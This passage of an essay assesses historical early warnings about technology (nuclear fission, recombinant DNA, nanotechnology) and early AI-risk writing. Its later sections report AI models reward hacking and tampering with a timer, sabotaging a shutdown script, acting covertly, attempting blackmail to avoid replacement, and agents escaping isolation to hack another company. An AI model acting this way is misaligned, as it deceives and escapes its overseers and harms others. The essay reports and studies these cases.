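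Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew, and that is hard to dispute for 1940. The scientists were also right about what would follow, and Niels Bohr had about a year in which to act, but politicians made the decisions. Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Churchill refused. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on known terms, but the petition never reached him.

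### The pause on recombinant DNA

The biologists who met at Asilomar, in California, had almost no lead time. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) describes how Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, in 1972. The next step was to put this combination, known as recombinant DNA, into living bacteria, but Berg stopped after another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected.

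In 1973 the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of the Asilomar conference, knew of nobody who had predicted it. The method suddenly let many laboratories make organisms whose dangers nobody could estimate. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary halt to some experiments, and scientists everywhere complied.

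The conference, held in February 1975, replaced the pause with rules. Experiments that seemed riskier required stricter precautions, and scientists were to postpone the most dangerous ones. For some work they had to use weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made its version of the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

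The feared hazards turned out to be almost non-existent. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so combining DNA from different species was less unusual than it had seemed. Grace found scientists divided over whether their predecessors should have known better. Many who wanted caution had never thought a disaster likely, so the harmless outcome does not prove them wrong. But people who had estimated an even lower risk were closer to the truth.

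In defense of the pause, it lasted only about seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The rules were stricter than necessary for several years, but the authorities relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Newcomers to the field, whose handling of microbes had shocked experienced colleagues, had to learn safe methods, which was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Berg also believed scientists won public trust by raising the alarm themselves.

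Others thought the caution did too much harm. Distillations recounts that James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a pause but later dismissed it as "a silly emotional response". By 1977 the controversy had left Berg with hardly any time for research. Baltimore thinks that concern about engineered biological weapons probably drew attention away from natural ones, which he considers more dangerous. The value of the delayed experiments is hard to estimate, so the claim that caution did little harm rests mainly on how short the pause was.

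It is less clear that the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. The precautions would prevent half the harm if each escape caused a few stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only extend the average wait from one month to two. The weakened bacteria also proved hardier than their designers had believed. Several participants noticed that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

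Without the conference, individual scientists might still have held off on risky experiments, as Berg did before there were any rules. Legislators might also have restricted the research. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned some of it, and Congress considered national controls. Grace thinks the conference plausibly helped scientists avoid regulation. Avoiding it benefited the public only if the scientists' own rules were better than the ones legislators would have imposed.

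The conference organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and they treated safety mainly as a matter of keeping organisms inside the laboratory. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that this approach does not fit crops and microbes meant for release. The early rules therefore shaped how people thought about uses that the conference had not addressed.

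### Drexler, Joy and Smalley

Drexler's warning has had by far the longest lead time, because the danger has not arrived after forty years. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would build objects by placing atoms and molecules in chosen positions. Nobody had a workable design, but living cells showed that molecular machinery was possible. Some assemblers would be able to copy themselves. In Drexler's example, if one machine and all its copies each made a new copy every 1,000 seconds, there would be more than 68 billion machines after ten hours. If such machines escaped and could make copies from ordinary matter, they might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo".

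Drexler wanted to prepare for nanotechnology rather than ban it, and he helped found the Foresight Institute in 1986 to do so. The institute later drew up guidelines that opposed machines able to copy themselves in the wild. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, went further in his April 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that people should give up some research in nanotechnology, genetics and robotics because self-replication made accidents and misuse so dangerous.

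President Clinton had announced a large national programme of nanotechnology research three months earlier. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was one of its leading supporters. In 2001 he argued that Drexler's assemblers could not work. He wrote that a machine would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, but that its "fingers" would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go.

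Drexler replied that assemblers would not need such fingers. He said they would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and that cells already build proteins without holding every atom separately. Smalley answered that the machinery of cells depends on water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. In their last exchange, published in 2003, he accused Drexler and his allies of frightening children. The two men never agreed on whether assemblers were possible. Smalley's objection was strong against the machine he described, but it did not rule out every way of positioning molecules.

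In December 2003, during the dispute, a new law authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for American nanotechnology. An earlier version had called for a study of whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible, but the final law replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves by ordinary chemistry. Most of the funding went to materials, electronics and medicine. Drexler's supporters blamed scientists who wanted to keep frightening stories away from their field. That probably played some part, but the funded work was also much closer to practical use, so agencies might have preferred it anyway.

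In 2004 Drexler himself argued that molecular factories would not need to copy themselves and that nobody was likely to create a runaway replicator by accident. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering treated self-replicating machines as too remote to need regulation and recommended more research on whether tiny manufactured particles harm people. Preparation for grey goo has so far averted nothing, because self-replicating machines would almost certainly still not exist without the warning. It may have reduced support for Drexler's research programme and drawn ethicists' attention away from existing technologies, where Nordmann wanted it.

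### What three cases can prove

People remember these cases because they are dramatic, so the cases are not a random sample of warnings. AI Impacts searched for early efforts against unfamiliar dangers that most scientists did not take seriously. It listed four, all about nuclear weapons, and Szilard was behind three. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases resembling AI in which scientists or companies restrained themselves, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar.

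Three cases are too few to establish a success rate. If early warnings helped half the time, three independent warnings would all fail one time in eight, and all succeed just as often. People also disagree about how to score the cases. Asilomar succeeded if its aim was to make laboratories safer, but it did not prevent a disaster if none was going to happen.

The details of these cases are more useful than the count, though they should not be treated as laws. Ord notes that the Soviet Union obtained American and British atomic secrets within roughly two months to two years, and infers that a leading AI developer could not rely on a long lead in which to make its systems safe. He concedes that Soviet spying may have been unusually successful, since no other country in the war achieved anything similar.

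The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that scientists are more likely to restrain themselves when the danger is obvious, the field is small, respected scientists and journals support restraint, and the government might otherwise step in. This fits Szilard's failure in 1935 and the secrecy of 1940, when physicists knew about fission and German troops were overrunning France. It also fits the biologists' pause and the weak response to Joy, who asked several large fields to give up research because of machines that nobody knew how to build.

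These conditions partly support Hanson's view that preparation works better once a technology has taken shape, but they also show that little time may remain by then. Physicists had about three months between learning of fission and the French publication that ended their first attempt at secrecy. The biologists managed with little preparation, although earlier debates about genetic engineering and a 1973 conference on tumour viruses had made them more alert to the risks. They could also halt their experiments while they decided what to do, whereas the physicists, with a war approaching, could not persuade every laboratory to do the same.

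## What early discussion of AI brought and what it cost

People warned about intelligent machines before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence". In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing told BBC radio listeners that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them eventually to take control. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from 1951, in which Turing mentions turning off the power "at strategic moments" to keep the machines subservient.

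The mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how a machine could do harm without any wish to rule. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory, set to maximise output, that bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than anyone will buy. He also warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points even if the country did not survive, if the scoring left out what the country wanted. Speed worried him too, because he thought people could eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task.

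One of his examples was a program that could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. That programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* includes his main point, that a machine "is not a genie" and any intentions it seems to have come from the programmer. But the bottle factory could ruin its owner without having any intentions of its own. Samuel also wrote that a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. This doesn't describe modern neural networks well, because they learn how to proceed from examples.

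I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the most influential early account. In 1965 he argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would then never have to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote this claim often leave out the condition. Good also wanted to speed up the technology he was warning about, because he believed human survival depended on building the machine early. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* says this in its opening sentence, which people who quote him also tend to leave out.

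By 1970, I. J. Good wanted an association to study the problem, and he hoped people would have "thoroughly discussed" the safeguards by 1980. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Good's explanation that an off switch might not be enough because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots.

The first research groups devoted to the subject were the Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, explains the Singularity Institute's purpose starting from Good's intelligence explosion. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off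 and to acquire resources. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a large audience. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), El Louadi, a critic of recent warnings, finds the same chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom in *AI 2027*.

### Predicted problems that appeared

Wiener's bottle factory now has many real counterparts. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, included it among five problems, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still cites that paper. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks. In one attempt it tampered with the timer so that its program appeared to run faster. When METR asked o3 whether such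 behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no.

Good's and Omohundro's concern about the off switch also has experimental support. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models problems to solve and warned them that a script would soon shut them down. The model o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. These were artificial tests, and most models obeyed the instruction. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what makes language models misbehave, cites Omohundro's paper and research on shutdown resistance.

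Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak or under observation and turn against people later. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of such acts in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made o3 more likely to reason that it was in a test, and that reasoning made covert acts less common, so they may fall less in real use than they did in the tests. Bostrom's scenario requires an AI patient enough to hide its intentions until it can win, but the models of 2025 often misbehaved clumsily and openly, which gave researchers a chance to study the problem.

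*How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026) describes a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents disobeyed their instructions and broke out of their isolated environments. They took over parts of the company's infrastructure, reached the internet and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel in Muehlhauser's timeline, features a program that learns to break into computers and spread through them.

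After the incident, Muehlhauser asked Claude to assess several early documents. Claude judged that Bostrom's book and a 2006 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky had both mostly described the problem correctly but the technology incorrectly. This is weak evidence, because Claude knew how things had turned out and Muehlhauser did not check its assessments. Still, the judgment is plausible. Early writers usually imagined an AI that consistently pursued one goal, whereas today's models first learn to imitate huge amounts of human writing.

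That difference affects how to interpret the experiments. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 discovered that a fictional company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, though the researchers had deliberately left it few other options. Omohundro's theory would explain the blackmail as a way to protect a goal. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) instead traces such behaviour to patterns of human interaction that models learn from training data. If that is right, the early theorists predicted the behaviour partly for the wrong reason, and their proposed remedies may not work.

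Early stories and essays about rogue AI may also have made AI models more likely to misbehave, because the models are trained on them. Nobody writing in 1965 could have foreseen this. Tice and colleagues tested the effect in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training small language models on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI made them misbehave less, so developers can counteract the effect.

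### Which work lasted

Early researchers named problems and also described how AI should behave. A 2015 paper by MIRI researchers and colleagues examined corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. Bengio and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on it. The idea was useful for language models because it describes how a system should behave, whatever happens inside it.

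Much of MIRI's mathematics has been less useful so far. One result showed that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate if each can prove that the other will cooperate. Today's models do not make decisions by searching for proofs about one another. A researcher whose early work contributed to this result says, in the discussion of *What just happened*, that the field has little connection to the AI now being developed and is "only" an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy.

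Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, defends this theoretical work in *What just happened*, his history of the field, because the deepest scientific ideas often apply far beyond the cases that inspired them. He also thinks MIRI's plan "failed gracefully", since it began by trying to understand intelligence instead of spending large sums on systems nobody understood. A commenter recalls that MIRI planned for years to have a small team build a self-improving AI, which would have been much more dangerous if it had worked. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many of the safety researchers interviewed criticised MIRI, but the interviewer could not find anyone there to give its side.

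People and skills have held their value better than particular theories, as Ord expected. The journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism in 2015 and wrote an article worrying that a movement capable of helping the world's poorest people was turning to a technology that did not exist. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, now says he was wrong. Among the people he met there were:

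- Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and co-founded Anthropic
- Amanda Askell, who shapes Claude's personality
- Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research

Matthews probably remembers these three because they became prominent. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet begun working full-time on AI safety at the time. Matthews also works for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, since renamed. Still, all three did influential work on the kind of AI that companies actually built, and took the subject seriously years before ChatGPT.

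### What laboratories and governments did differently

Early discussion of AI has most clearly influenced how companies test their models. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Few people would have thought of testing a chatbot for this without the earlier arguments about self-preservation. Later that year Anthropic published a policy linking stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities, and other companies adopted similar policies. Some decisions have been costly to the companies, such as Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

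Governments also drew on people the field had trained. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes within a year of ChatGPT's release. The American institute appointed Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, as its head of AI safety, and the British one recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had done safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind. Neither government could have trained such specialists in a few months, so these hires are good evidence for the value of lead time.

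It is harder to show that any of this made AI safer. One reader of *The AI people have been right a lot* replied that there is no clear evidence that the movement has improved AI's course, and that films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made people familiar with dangerous machines. Films cannot, however, supply a government with people who know how to test a model. But such specialists did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, which happened at a company with a large safety staff.

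### Whether worry about AI sped it up

Some people who feared AI helped create the companies now building it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had met the investor Peter Thiel through Yudkowsky in 2010, at an event Thiel co-hosted with the Singularity Institute. Thiel told Sebastian Mallaby that Yudkowsky's endorsement carried great weight, according to Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo cites. Thiel's fund invested in DeepMind, although his partner Luke Nosek was mainly responsible for the decision.

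The origins of OpenAI are even better documented. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that machines with superhuman intelligence were probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*. Three months later he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In its launch announcement that December, OpenAI said it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly".

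In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was partly a taunt, since Yudkowsky was publicly condemning OpenAI's work. "More than anyone else" is hard to believe, given what chip designers and the inventors of deep learning contributed. But his claim about DeepMind matches Thiel's account, and Altman was in a good position to know why OpenAI began.

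Researchers worried about AI also made technical contributions. henryaj gives two examples in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*. Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. They intended it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models into useful assistants. Researchers with similar concerns helped discover scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. The laws made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model.

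The usual defence is that someone else would have built the same systems. Google was investing heavily in neural networks before OpenAI existed, and in 2017 its researchers, who were not trying to protect the world from AI, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Computing power was also becoming cheaper every year. AI would therefore very probably have kept advancing without the people who feared it.

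It is more plausible that they brought the date forward. henryaj cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of how OpenAI decided to train a very large language model on ten thousand Nvidia chips. Amodei insisted on using all of them, although many colleagues doubted the idea would work and some wanted to proceed more gradually. henryaj adds that Anthropic, which Amodei later co-founded, was testing its first Claude privately before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic did not release that version to the public, so concern about safety delayed one product as well as hastening others.

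If early discussion doubled the safety work done every year, a rough calculation suggests that the gain would disappear if it also brought transformative AI forward by more than about 2.3 years. The calculation assumes that safety work grows by 35% a year, about the rate at which the technical workforce may have grown after 2015. The last year before transformative AI then contributes 1 − 1/1.35, or about 26%, of all the work done by that date, and bringing AI forward by a year loses that share. With the doubling, the total would still be 2 × 0.74, or about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been. The 2.3-year threshold is log 2 / log 1.35.

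Nobody knows how much early discussion sped up AI or how much it increased safety work, and the calculation assumes that an hour of work is equally useful whoever does it and whenever they do it. But it shows that early discussion could have been worthwhile even if it sped up AI by a year or two. The case against early discussion is stronger if much of the safety work has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that it must be done in stages that each build on the last.

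Ngo blames a habit he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and then become a major cause of it. He regards Altman's email as a central example. One reader thinks this is too kind to Altman, who may simply have seen a chance to gain power. Another doubts that there was a better alternative, because making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to attract people who wanted to build it.

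That last point is a real drawback of public warnings, but the documents suggest that some kinds of discussion were riskier than others. AI development sped up mostly because people introduced founders to investors, persuaded rich people that AI would be immensely powerful, and built AI systems in order to study them. Wiener's article in *Science*, by contrast, did not lead to the founding of a company.

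The belief that AI will transform the world may also encourage recklessness. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport calls OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack negligent and suggests that commitment to futurist ideas drives much of AI companies' irresponsible behaviour. He bases this on conversations with people connected to the companies and admits that OpenAI's hopes of selling shares to the public may have mattered too.

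### Whether early alarm costs credibility

Hanson fears that premature alarms about AI will lead the public to dismiss later ones as "erroneous fear mongering", as AI Impacts puts it. Samuel is an early example. In comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and said that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. After twenty-one years without a disaster, he was more confident that there was nothing to fear, although the machines Wiener had in mind did not yet exist.

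About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so they offer a way to test whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

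Later research is less clear. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found that people believed warnings were more accurate than they were, and that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they would take shelter. The casualty study deserves more weight because it measured what happened to people, not what they said they would do. But areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways its researchers could not measure.

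Even the larger estimates suggest that false alarms weaken later warnings without making them useless. But tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI. A single official agency issues a tornado warning, and people usually find out within an hour whether it was right. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with each other, and some of these warnings take decades to test. When a predicted date passes without the predicted change, people may therefore distrust everyone who makes a similar claim, or they may hardly notice.

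*AI 2027* will soon test this more directly. Ord expects people to hold it against its authors, and perhaps against others concerned about AI, if 2027 passes without the events it describes. Many newspapers reported it as a firm prediction, though its authors meant it to illustrate what could happen. They are partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Eli Lifland has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, and that when his view shifted to 2028, changing the nearly finished scenario would have taken too much work. One of Ord's readers thought a later date would have been wiser, because the public would otherwise dismiss the authors as technology enthusiasts who are always wrong. Another replied that people may need a warning about a serious danger even if it has less than a 50% chance of arriving so soon.

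Polls do not yet show the public losing interest. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. The figure was 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT and the first wave of public warnings about extinction, and 50% in 2025. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans at least somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race was 46% in April 2023 and 43% in mid-2025, so two years of warnings without a catastrophe had made little difference. But these polls don't measure whether people trust those who give the warnings, and a stable average could hide some people becoming more worried while others stop listening.

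Correct forecasts can also build credibility. Matthews once saw the small number of worried people as a sign that they were wrong. He now trusts them much more, partly because some of them also forecast AI's progress in 2025 very accurately. He still doubts their most extreme predictions, such as 30% annual economic growth, but he no longer dismisses them. If society had heard nothing from these people before 2023, it would have had no such record to judge them by.

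Stating the uncertainty in a warning may limit the damage if the warning turns out to be premature. In a 2015 experiment by the psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers decided whether to treat roads against ice on the advice of a forecasting system. Many false alarms made them trust the advice less and decide worse, but when the advice included the probability of freezing, they followed it more often and made better decisions. Ord suggests a similar approach for AI, which is to say that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Nobody could then fairly call the warning a false alarm if transformative AI has not arrived by 2030.
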